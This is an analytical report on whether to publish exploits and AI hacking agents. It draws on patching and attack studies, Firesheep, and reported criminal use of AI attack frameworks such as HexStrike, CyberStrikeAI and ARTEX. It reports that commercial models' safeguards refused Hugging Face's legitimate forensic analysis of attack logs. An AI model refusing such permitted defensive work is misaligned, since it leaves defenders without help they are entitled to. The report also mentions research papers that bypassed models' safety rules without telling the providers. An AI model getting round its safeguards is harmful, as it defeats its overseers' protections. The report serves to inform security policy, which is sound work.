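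Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero, routinely warns the public about a flaw without releasing the code to exploit it at the same time. Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, the team says publicly that it has found a flaw about a week after telling the maker. Its public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, names the maker and the product and gives the date when the maker's 90 days run out. One entry covers a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The team withholds technical details and proof-of-concept code until the deadline, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. This puts some pressure on the maker without giving attackers a tool, but it depends on Project Zero's reputation.

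In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers warned that they had designed circuits, which are sequences of operations for a quantum computer, that would break the elliptic curve cryptography protecting cryptocurrencies. They concluded that the first machines able to run these circuits could break a key in as little as nine minutes. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the team kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify a claim without learning the details behind it. This gave the warning more support than the team's reputation alone. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, describes the approach as a compromise that gave defenders what they needed to plan without giving attackers what they needed to attack. SecurityWeek reports that Google developed it with the US government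 and proposes it as a model for other quantum researchers.

Google's use of a zero-knowledge proof in place of publishing its circuits ran into two problems. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's proving software to forge a proof that it had a better circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) says that Google fixed the bugs and that its scientific claims still stand. Other people then reproduced and improved the secret circuits within about two months, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year. The warning reached defenders immediately, and secrecy delayed the tool by about two months. That delay matters little when the attack needs a much larger quantum computer than today's, but it would matter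 more for an attack that works now.

A zero-knowledge proof also suits a mathematical claim better than a practical one. Somebody has to run a hacking agent to find out whether it can get into most hospitals' networks. Restricted access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, can let outsiders run one without a public release.

Hacking agents are particularly hard to publish responsibly. Someone who writes an exploit can wait until the vendor has patched the flaw, but an agent attacks whatever its user points it at. As Happe and colleagues note, its developer has no single vendor to notify and no patch to wait for. The agent can also become more dangerous after publication, when users connect a better model. Cochise, an agent by Happe and Cito, became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models that appeared around November 2025. A developer could therefore correctly judge an agent too weak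 to be dangerous, only for the next generation of models to make it dangerous.

Happe and colleagues conclude that developers should withhold a tool that aids misuse significantly more than defence, and admit that this contradicts the hacker tradition of full disclosure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the same position on open-weight models, arguing that a developer who can't release one safely shouldn't release it. This position moves the burden of proof from whoever wants secrecy, where the full-disclosure tradition puts it, to the publisher.

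Patrick Fussell, a professional attacker who heads adversary simulation at IBM, has long thought that sharing attack tools among professionals usually does more good than harm. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he doubts that the good will keep outweighing the harm, because whatever researchers publish can become training data for models that help beginners attack. Six years ago, a beginner had to read carefully, set up a lab and work through failures, which gave defenders time. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups. But if a model can turn a written description into a working attack, a detailed warning gives attackers much of what the code would, and withholding the code protects less than it used to.

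### What authors of hacking agents report

If publishers have to justify their tools, academic papers are a good place to look for their reasons. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present autonomous hacking agents.

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the authors' own lab or test target | 49 | 91% |
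| The agent's potential for misuse (dual use) | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Any countermeasure for defenders | 17 | 31% |
| Bypassing a model's safety rules | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete mitigation against misuse | 8 | 15% |

None of the nine papers that bypassed a model's safety rules reported telling the model's provider about the bypass. Eleven percent of the papers printed the agent's attack prompts without releasing the full code. Only two papers said that better models would make their agents easier to abuse.

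Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through a database search that returned 215, and the other 19 among 186 papers citing two early works in the field. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discusses misuse or advises defenders, and discussed hard cases with Cito. They drew the points mainly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethics for computing research, and from conferences' 2026 rules. For most points, the score recorded whether the paper addressed the matter explicitly, partly or not at all. Two language models also scored the papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

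The 15% figure depends heavily on what counts as a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted reporting a flaw or a safety bypass to the company concerned, restricting access to the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Four of the eight papers qualified only because their authors withheld or restricted the code, which someone who believes that publication helps defenders wouldn't call a mitigation. That person might count general advice on securing a system, since most of the agents use well-known attacks that such advice would help to stop. Including general advice raises the share to 33%. Happe and Cito also tried very charitably treating all unreleased code as withheld for safety and all lab protection as awareness of misuse. 52 papers then count as recognising the danger and 38 as doing something about it.

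The study measures only what authors wrote, so a team that warned a company but didn't mention it in its paper would get no credit for the warning. Happe and Cito also scored some of their own work. They left out benchmarks and tools released without a paper, and they didn't measure whether anyone misused the agents.

Publishing a warning without the tool wouldn't serve most authors' stated reasons for building the agents. In 39 of the 54 papers, they mention the shortage of penetration testers or wider access to security testing, and in only eight do they mention preparing defenders. A warning alone doesn't help a small company test its network. But these authors would still have to show that the extra testing outweighs the extra attacks, and only four of the papers explicitly weigh harms against benefits and explain the decision to go ahead.

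### Conference rules

Security conferences have started to require such explanations. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, EuroS&P, CCS, NDSS and AsiaCCS. All six can reject a paper over its ethics, but only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require a separate ethics section, and only USENIX Security always requires authors to discuss mitigations. None requires every paper to discuss misuse. The EuroS&P and AsiaCCS rules cover ethics in a sentence or two.

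USENIX requires authors to add an appendix of up to a page that considers everyone the research might affect, including society at large. In it, they list the harms they have and haven't reduced, and explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it. USENIX also tells authors and reviewers to acknowledge that the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish.

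The same conference also requires authors to share the code and data needed to evaluate a paper when they submit it, and to keep anything they share public if the conference accepts the paper. They may withhold an attack that others could misuse "before defenses are deployed", provided they explain why. Like an embargo, this exception has no natural end when nobody can fix the weakness.

Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will have much effect, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without reducing any. An agent that runs only in a closed lab usually needs no ethics review, and if it uses known attacks, its authors have no new flaw to report. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask specifically how authors will release the code and what defenders can do about it.

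### Who benefits from withholding

Critics of withholding object that it gives more power to those who already have it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says one benefit of open weights is that they spread the ability to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. Happe and colleagues worry that closed models leave Europe and the Global South dependent on the American and government-policed Chinese companies that provide most of them. They still recommend keeping models with offensive abilities closed and checking customers' identities.

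Restrictions on attack code can also shut out defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted model ready for such emergencies.

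*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this objection mathematically. It assumes that when a developer withholds a capability, each group finds a substitute at its own constant yearly rate λ, so the probability that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Releasing the capability at that point would raise the group's probability of access by the same amount. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance, so a release would add more to the defenders' access.

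Unskilled attackers, by contrast, gain nearly all of the capability from a release, because they have almost no other way to get it (λ is close to zero). Whether a release does more harm than good then depends on how many such attackers there are, how much damage they do and whether defenders use what they gain. Commey treats the rates as illustrations, since nobody has measured them. But the model's result changes with the type of attacker, so neither side can win the argument by pointing to only one.

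Restrictions can also fail to keep attack tools from criminals. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) gives the example of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool. Its maker verified buyers, but most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet ran clearly cracked copies. Honest people without money have fewer options, and *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019) lists shared code as a way for them to learn and show employers their skills. Fussell concedes that private groups will make it harder for newcomers to enter the field. He also counts it as a gain that the gap between professionals and everyone else will widen again, though his company sells professional attack services and so has an interest in that outcome.

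Withholding also makes results harder to check. If a team reports that its agent broke into a test network but keeps the agent secret, other researchers can't tell whether the agent is capable or the network was easy to break into. Trail of Bits found the bugs in Google's proof by examining the proving software, so even a method designed to replace trust needed outside inspection. Happe and Cito also found that papers that released code or prompts discussed the danger of misuse more often than the others did (70% against 44%).

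Finally, whoever decides what to withhold may have a stake in the decision. Commey points out that restricted access protects a laboratory's subscription income and its hold over customers whether or not it improves security. A company may also have a stake in release, since giving a model away can undercut a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse. Mistakes in publishing are easier to notice than mistakes in withholding, because victims can complain, while defenders may never learn that what they lacked existed. Commey would have laboratories record whom they expect a restriction to delay and on what evidence, and reconsider the restriction when a comparable foreign model appears or the cost of running one falls sharply.

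## How published exploits affected patching and attacks on ordinary software

Both sides of the argument cite the record of ordinary software, where researchers have counted patches and attacks for more than twenty years. Most of the academic studies measure the effect of disclosing a flaw, which tells the public that it exists and roughly how it works. Those studies can't show the added effect of publishing an exploit, which also gives people the means to use the flaw.

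### How quickly makers patch

The best evidence that publicity speeds up repair comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They studied patch release times using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a still-unpatched flaw on a given day. If that daily chance rose from a steady 1% to a steady 2.5%, for example, the average time to a patch would fall from 100 days to 40.

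Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that keep their code private. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, which suggests that the pressure depends partly on who discloses the flaw. These findings support Schneier's claim that makers respond to publicity. But Arora and colleagues measured the effect of making a flaw public, so their result doesn't show how much pressure a published exploit would add.

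The result may also depend on the statistical model. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the team's data from 2001 to 2003 and found the opposite pattern in the raw figures, with publicly disclosed flaws going unpatched for longer. According to the blog, this was because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fixed those first. After allowing for severity, year and type of maker, it concluded that patches took about 35% longer when the finder told only the maker. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones.

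This is shaky independent support for Arora and colleagues. The model fits poorly (an R-squared of 0.148, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the blog's interpretation seems to be backwards. It uses a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient means that patching happens sooner. The averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive, so unless the variable is mislabelled, the model implies that makers patched privately reported flaws faster. Arora and colleagues confirmed their result on a second data set, and theirs remains the better estimate. But it describes makers twenty years ago, before most private reports came with a deadline for publication.

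### Attacks after a flaw becomes public

Disclosure also attracts attackers. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe a way to track attacks before and after a flaw becomes public. They started from public lists of flaws and looked up the names of the malware that the antivirus company Symantec had linked to each one. They then collected the fingerprints of every malicious file that Symantec's software had caught under those names, and searched the download histories of 11 million computers for the first appearance of each file. If someone had downloaded a file before the flaw was disclosed, attackers must already have known about the flaw.

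The search found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. Attackers had used them in secret for 312 days on average, and in one case for 30 months. This is good evidence that attackers may already know about flaws that researchers are keeping quiet. But most of the secret attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. One exception was Conficker, a worm that infected about 370,000 machines before anyone noticed.

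After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, measured by the number of malware variants (distinct malicious files) rather than victims. Between 183 and 85,000 more variants appeared each day, depending on the flaw. Criminals often repackage one exploit as many files to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase and think that other malware writers adopted proven exploits.

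The method covers only Windows software and Symantec customers who agreed to share data, and it misses attacks that don't use an executable file, such as many attacks through websites. It also includes only flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show the effect of disclosing a flaw that attackers don't already know about. Disclosure often comes with a patch, an exploit or both, which makes it hard to say what the new attackers were responding to.

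Disclosure has some downside for the original attackers. Bilge and Dumitras mention that buyers of secret exploits sometimes pay in instalments and stop paying if a patch appears.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) comes closer to comparing the two policies. It compares flaws that went through full disclosure with flaws whose finders first told only the maker or a security company. Mitra and Ransbotham matched individual flaws to 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of an attack. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya.

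Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised a firm's daily risk of a first attack. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, the two researchers infer that full disclosure speeds up defences and that attackers move on once an attack stops working. They therefore decline to recommend either policy.

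That inference is reasonable, but they observed attackers giving up and did not observe defenders patching. Attackers might also have dropped a flaw because so many rivals were using it. The same number of attacks may also do different amounts of harm. An alert records only an attempt, and an attempt in the first week, before most firms have installed a patch, is more likely to succeed than one three months later.

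Full disclosure also had a greater effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose times when security staff are stretched. If so, a mass release such as Exploitarium does more harm than releasing the same exploits one at a time, and the many flaws that AI now finds make every release somewhat riskier.

### Kenna Security's study of exploits

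The largest body of evidence on exploits comes from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. It commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse its customers' data. Its 2021 report, *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, covers nearly 500 organisations with 13 million computers and other devices, and almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws and attackers had used 3.7% of them, but only 1.3% were in both groups.

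The report is best known for its claim that attacks come 98 days earlier when an exploit is published before the patch. The previous volume put the figure at 47 days. For both figures, Cyentia compared flaws whose exploit came out before the patch with those whose exploit came out after it. For each group, it plotted a line showing the share of recorded attack activity that had occurred by each date, relative to the patch's release. Each figure is the average gap between the two lines.

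The gap grew because the second study followed the attacks for longer. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) used 473 flaws published in 2019 and stopped in June 2020. Volume 7 used four years of flaws and followed attacks for up to two years after the patch. The gap between the two lines widens over time, so a longer study gives a larger average. Kenna Security tells readers not to make much of the difference between 47 and 98.

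Both figures measure the gap between attacks on one group of flaws and attacks on another, but people have often wrongly presented them as attackers' lead over defenders. The company's press release, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), called the 47 days a "head start". Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* explained the 98 days as a period in which attackers hit more machines than defenders could protect. Volume 6 compares attackers with defenders in a separate calculation, which found that over about 15 months, attacks spread faster than repairs for 9 months in general, and for 12 months when the exploit came before the patch.

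Volume 7 also tested whether early exploits help defenders. The table combines its figures with others from the same study, reported in SC Media's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

| Measure | Exploit before patch | Patch before exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix a machine, in the first year | 63 days | 53 days |
| Time until organisations had fixed half the affected machines | 112 days | 97 days |
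| Machines fixed after 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Machines fixed after 6 months | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| Machines fixed after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median wait for a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

A signature is a detection rule built into a security product, so the last row counts against the argument that public exploits help people write such rules. Kenna Security suspects that security companies get advance notice when the flaw's finder and the software's maker cooperate, and lose it when an exploit appears without warning. These figures are too old to test McKee's claim that a model can now write a rule within seconds of receiving an exploit.

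The rows about fixing machines are weaker evidence than they look. The study counts days from the publication of the flaw. When the exploit came before the patch, organisations had nothing to install at first, so they started late whatever effect the exploit had. The figures also measure how quickly customers install patches, not how quickly software makers write them. Kenna Security nevertheless concludes that the argument for early exploits as a way to get quicker patches "holds little water". Its data show that a public exploit doesn't make customers hurry, but they don't test the claim by Schneier and the interviewees in Al Alsadi and colleagues' study that it makes the maker hurry.

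The report's largest figures come from comparing flaws with and without public exploit code, regardless of when the code appeared. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine, those with public code had nearly 30 times as much.

### Why the correlation may mislead

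A serious flaw in popular software attracts both exploit writers and attackers. If a flaw lets anyone take over a common mail server, for example, criminals would attack it often even if no researcher published an exploit. In Volume 6, Kenna Security said it still had to account for confounding factors of this sort. Volume 7 says the study had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, but the study tested only three hypotheses, and this wasn't one of them.

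Volume 7 contains one piece of evidence against the objection. Attacks spread at much the same pace regardless of a flaw's official severity score, so attackers seem to mostly ignore those scores. But a severity score doesn't measure how many people use the software or how valuable their data is. The comparison also covers only the timing of attacks, not their number.

Slow patching alone could explain the 98-day figure. Researchers often publish an exploit because the software maker has ignored them, and a maker who takes months to release a patch also gives attackers months to act before it arrives. Suppose attackers start using two flaws 60 days after each is discovered. One maker releases a patch on day 20 and the other on day 100. Relative to the patch date, attacks on the second flaw start 80 days earlier. If a researcher had published an exploit for the second flaw on day 90, it would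 seem to have brought the attacks forward, even though they had started 30 days before it was published.

Attacks that use public code may also be easier to detect. Kenna Security raised this possibility in 2020 and later tested it. If attacks had been going on undetected, sensors should have recorded a burst of them as soon as a signature became available. For 17% of flaws, the first detection came on the day the signature arrived, but those detections made up less than 0.2% of recorded activity. Better detection therefore probably doesn't explain why the attacks came earlier. It could still explain part of the 15-fold difference if sensors miss more attacks when no exploit code has been published. Some of the recorded activity also comes from penetration testers, who use public exploits.

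Researchers can avoid some of these problems by tracking the same flaw before and after its exploit appears, because the software is equally popular on both dates. The first report in the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks jumped five-fold when exploit code came out. This is better evidence that exploit code increases attacks. But exploits tend to appear around the same time as the patch and the public announcement, either of which could also set off attacks.

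ProxyLogon, a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, shows how hard it is to separate attacks caused by a published exploit from those that would have happened anyway. Attackers were already using the flaw in January 2021. Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and a researcher put an exploit on GitHub on 9 March, when perhaps half of the vulnerable servers were still unpatched. Help Net Security's *Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?* (2021), a commentary from the security company Radware, links the exploit to three criminal campaigns, on 9, 12 and 19 March. The first began the day the exploit was published, so the exploit had very little time to cause it. Of ten advanced hacking groups that used the flaw by the end of March, six were using it before the exploit was published and four appeared afterwards.

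The same commentary describes a flaw in F5's networking equipment. F5 released a patch on 10 March 2021 but withheld details of the flaw to give customers time to install it. By 15 March several researchers had worked out the flaw from the patch and published exploits, and within three days attackers were scanning the internet for unpatched equipment. This is a clearer case against publishing, since the commentary mentions no attacks before the exploits appeared. But criminals can also work out a flaw from its patch, and AI has since made that easier.

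Kenna Security had a commercial interest in the findings. It treated a published exploit as a sign that a flaw was dangerous, and advised organisations in its report to track new exploits and patch those flaws first. That advice is sound even if publishing exploits causes no attacks, because a hospital deciding what to patch first needs only a reliable warning sign. A researcher deciding whether to publish an exploit needs to know whether publication leads to attacks. Publication very likely causes some of the 15-fold difference, since ready-made code saves attackers work, but nobody has shown how much.

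### How soon attacks begin now

Attacks now follow publication more quickly than they did when most of these studies collected their data. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean is higher because attackers start exploiting some flaws long after publication. These figures cover only flaws on the list, and they would also fall if CISA had become quicker at adding them.

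Rapid7 also counted flaws that a prediction system rated very likely to be exploited but that nobody was yet known to have exploited. It found 338 in 2024 and 65 in 2025.

Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026) goes further and says that the average first attack now comes seven days before disclosure. Attackers use some zero-days secretly for months, which can put the average before disclosure even if they don't know about most flaws in advance. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, 15% more than the year before, out of tens of thousands of newly published flaws. An exploit published at disclosure can't have caused the first attack on any of those 90, though it may have brought in many more attackers.

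The best-known recent case is React2Shell, a flaw in the website-building toolkit React. It let an attacker run code on a server with a single web request. React's developers announced the flaw and released a patch on 3 December 2025.

Amazon's security team saw groups linked to China trying to use the flaw within hours of the announcement, some of them with published exploits that didn't work. A working exploit became public about a day later. The announcement and the patch were therefore enough to start the attacks. This complicates McKee's account in SC Media, which blames a public exploit for the attacks of the first hours. The working code probably widened the attacks, because it reached people who couldn't have written their own, but holding it back for a week would not have given website owners a week without attacks in which to patch.

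### A worked exposure window

If publishing an exploit makes both the software maker and attackers act faster, the effect on a particular user depends on how fast that user installs patches. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A researcher finds a flaw that one criminal group already uses. If the researcher reports it privately on day 0, the software's maker releases a patch on day 90, and other attackers work out the flaw from the patch by day 100. If the researcher instead publishes an exploit on day 0, other attackers adapt it by day 10, and the embarrassed maker releases a patch on day 12. In either case, three users install the patch 1, 10 and 60 days after its release.

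| User installs the patch after | Days open to the criminal group: private report | Days open to the criminal group: publication | Days open to everyone else: private report | Days open to everyone else: publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 91 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 days | 100 | 22 | 0 | 12 |
| 60 days | 150 | 72 | 50 | 62 |

Publication protects all three users from the criminal group 78 days sooner, but it exposes the fastest user to everyone else for 3 extra days and the other two for 12 extra days each. If a day of exposure to everyone else is ten times as dangerous as a day of exposure to the group alone, the extra exposure is equivalent to 30 days for the fastest user and 120 days for each of the others. On that assumption, the 78 days gained outweigh the added danger only for the fastest user.

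Publication would be worse for everybody if the maker were slower. If the patch took until day 30 despite the pressure, even the fastest user would be exposed to any attacker for 21 days and would lose overall. The danger ratio of ten is a guess, but Bilge and Dumitras's findings suggest that secret attacks usually reach few machines and that public attacks reach many more.

Real users differ even more than the three in the table. Organisations in Kenna Security's study took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, which often update themselves, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. Publishing an exploit for a web browser therefore puts other people's machines at much less risk than publishing one for a company's accounting system.

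### Firesheep

The case for publishing an exploit is strongest when users don't have to install the fix themselves, as with Firesheep. Eric Butler, a software developer in Seattle, released it on 24 October 2010 at ToorCon, a hacker conference in San Diego. It exploited a weakness in large websites, most of which encrypted the page where users typed their passwords but then returned to an unencrypted connection. After login, the browser identified the user by sending a cookie, a short piece of text, with every request. On an open Wi-Fi network, anyone nearby could read that cookie and use it to act as the user without learning the password.

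Experts had known this for years. Robert Graham of Errata Security demonstrated the attack on a Gmail account at the Black Hat conference in 2007 and released tools for it, but they took some skill to use. Butler turned the attack into an add-on for the Firefox browser. It listed the people logged in nearby, with their names and photographs, and a double click opened the chosen person's account. More than 100,000 people downloaded it within days. Butler's stated aim was to make websites protect their users. The remedy, encrypting the whole visit, was already known, and each site could apply it on its own servers.

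| Site | Offered encryption for the whole visit | Made it the default | Under way before Firesheep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 | Yes, and finished |
| Hotmail | November 2010 | Not at first | Yes, Microsoft had promised it in spring 2010 |
| GitHub | November 2010 | November 2010 | No known plan; GitHub presented the change as a response to this kind of attack |
| Facebook | January 2011 | From November 2012 in North America, by July 2013 everywhere | Partly, by Facebook's account |
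| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 | No public commitment |
| Yahoo Mail | January 2013 | January 2014 | No public commitment |

Google had encrypted Gmail by default nine months before Firesheep appeared, so the change can't count as a success for the tool. In June 2009, 38 security and privacy researchers had written to Google's chief executive to ask for it. Google made the change in January 2010, just after announcing that hackers in China had broken into its systems. Its engineers later reported that the change added less than 1% to the load on Gmail's processors, which weakened the usual excuse that encrypting everything cost too much. The letter, the intrusion and falling costs had thus led Google to act without a new attack tool, although Graham's demonstration had already shown what could happen.

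Days after Firesheep's release, Facebook said it was already testing encrypted connections and hoped to offer them within months. It did so on 26 January 2011, 94 days after Butler released the tool. But Facebook was also under other pressure. Earlier that month, it had moved its users in Tunisia to encrypted connections after someone there began stealing their passwords on a national scale. Twitter added its option for encrypted connections in March 2011, days after the US Federal Trade Commission finalised a settlement with the company over earlier break-ins. Between the two launches, US senator Charles Schumer had written to Twitter, Amazon and Yahoo asking them to encrypt their sites, citing how easy such attacks had become.

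An optional setting protected only people who found it and turned it on. Everyone else had to wait for the companies to make it the default, which Twitter did about 16 months after Butler's release and Facebook did after almost three years. Throughout that time, anyone could download Firesheep and use it in a café. Nobody measured how many people used it against strangers, and the download figures include the many who only wanted to see whether it worked.

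Firesheep is still the strongest example for people who favour publication. The weakness was already public, so Butler gave skilled attackers nothing new, and the companies that could fix it had not done so for years. GitHub acted within weeks, and the timing suggests Facebook and Twitter moved sooner than they otherwise would have. Yahoo took the longest, making encryption the default for its mail users in January 2014, more than three years after Firesheep and a few months after newspapers began reporting on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

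## Who used AI hacking tools after they were published

Firesheep's download figures could not show how many people used it against strangers, and it is just as hard to tell how many have misused the AI attack frameworks that developers have published since the summer of 2025. The evidence that attackers used a given tool ranges from none to detailed investigations of break-ins.

| Tool | Published | What connects it to attackers | Strength of the evidence |
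|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | July 2025 | About 11,000 downloads by unknown people | Very weak |
| HexStrike AI | August 2025 | Forum posts in 2025, and a US agency's brief statement in 2026 | Good that attackers used it, weak on how soon |
| PromptLock | August 2025 | Nothing, since it was a university prototype | None |
| CyberStrikeAI | By January 2026 | A server linked to a large campaign, and one documented intrusion | Good for the intrusion, moderate for the campaign |
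| ARTEX | July 2026 | An FBI alert, known victims and several companies' investigations | Strong |

### How the frameworks work, and the tools before them

The operator of an attack framework types a goal in ordinary language, such as getting into a company's customer database. The framework passes the goal to a language model, which divides it into tasks for several agents, each a copy of the model with its own instructions. An agent chooses a program to run, such as one that lists the company's websites. The framework runs the program and returns the output as text, which the agent uses to choose its next step. If one agent finds a password, the others can try it elsewhere. This continues until the agents succeed or the operator stops them.

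Criminals also adopted the testing tools that came before these frameworks. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011, after Microsoft dismissed his report that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a recoverable form. Microsoft stopped Windows from doing this by default in 2013, with Windows 8.1. But intruders were using Mimikatz within months of its release, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware used its technique to spread through company networks.

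Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking tool, once outnumbered licensed ones online. From 2023 the tool's owner, Fortra, worked with Microsoft to get court orders against servers running cracked copies. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years. It could go to court because those copies broke its licence. Developers who release a tool under an open-source licence usually can't do this, because they have allowed everyone to copy it.

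### HexStrike AI, Villager and PromptLock

HexStrike AI connects a language model to more than 150 existing security programs. In early September 2025, soon after the tool's release, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use for remote access. Some said they had already broken in.

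People who sell access to hacked machines have an incentive to boast, so these posts are weak evidence. Attackers were also already using one of the flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so a break-in that week may not have involved HexStrike. Better evidence came more than a year later, when CISA listed HexStrike among the frameworks it had seen attackers use. But CISA gave no dates or cases, so the claim that criminals began using HexStrike within days still depends on the forum posts.

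Villager is a similar framework from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, which put it on the main public library of Python software in July 2025. The security company Straiker counted about 11,000 downloads in two months and warned that Villager could become the AI successor to Cobalt Strike. Download counts also include repeat installations and automated copying by other sites. Straiker named no victims, and Villager isn't among CISA's examples, so this evidence shows only that the tool was easy to get.

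The PromptLock case shows how malware can be counted as criminal use without evidence of an attack. In August 2025 the antivirus company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET said that it looked like an unfinished proof-of-concept and that it had seen no attacks, but media outlets widely covered it as a new criminal development.

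Researchers at New York University created PromptLock and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing whether antivirus products would detect it. VirusTotal checks suspicious files and shares them with security companies. The researchers said the program wouldn't work outside their laboratory. PromptLock is therefore not evidence of criminal use, though it might still be listed as a criminal AI attack if they hadn't come forward.

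### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate campaign

CyberStrikeAI is the first of these tools with a reasonably firm connection to real break-ins. The security company Team Cymru found it running at 21 internet addresses in January and February 2026. One of these addresses belonged to attackers who had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic into an organisation's network.

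Amazon, which investigated the campaign, found that the attackers looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and got in with weak passwords where the owner required no second proof of identity. They didn't use any flaw in the firewalls. Amazon thought the attackers had limited skills and used commercial AI services to work on a larger scale.

CyberStrikeAI's own contribution is hard to judge. The tool was on a server the attackers used, but that doesn't show it carried out the break-ins. People were guessing weak passwords with simple scripts long before language models existed. Fortinet, which made the hacked devices, also had no flaw to patch. Owners could have protected themselves with measures that security agencies had recommended for years. Without those measures, they would have been open to anyone with an ordinary password-guessing script, even if CyberStrikeAI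 had been withheld.

A smaller case is better documented. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructs an intrusion into Amazon's cloud service from the service's activity logs. The intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight user identities in four accounts. At one point the intruder sent 56 commands in 141 milliseconds. That speed shows the commands were automated, but not necessarily by AI, since an ordinary script can send them that fast.

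### ARTEX from release to the FBI alert

The evidence for ARTEX is much stronger. According to Greig, its developer is a Chinese cybersecurity engineer who uses the name Autumn-27. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, while Greig puts it in August. Within ten weeks the project had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The FBI lists targets in ten sectors, including finance, government, healthcare, energy and semiconductors. In South Korea, attackers seeking money took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions.

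Another campaign went through ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other organisations' computers. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed it to hackers backed by the Chinese state. In one version of its alert, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. In the version reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the compromise resulted only in "attempted sign-ins" to them. Because some of those attempts may have failed, it is safer to describe the accounts as targeted than as breached.

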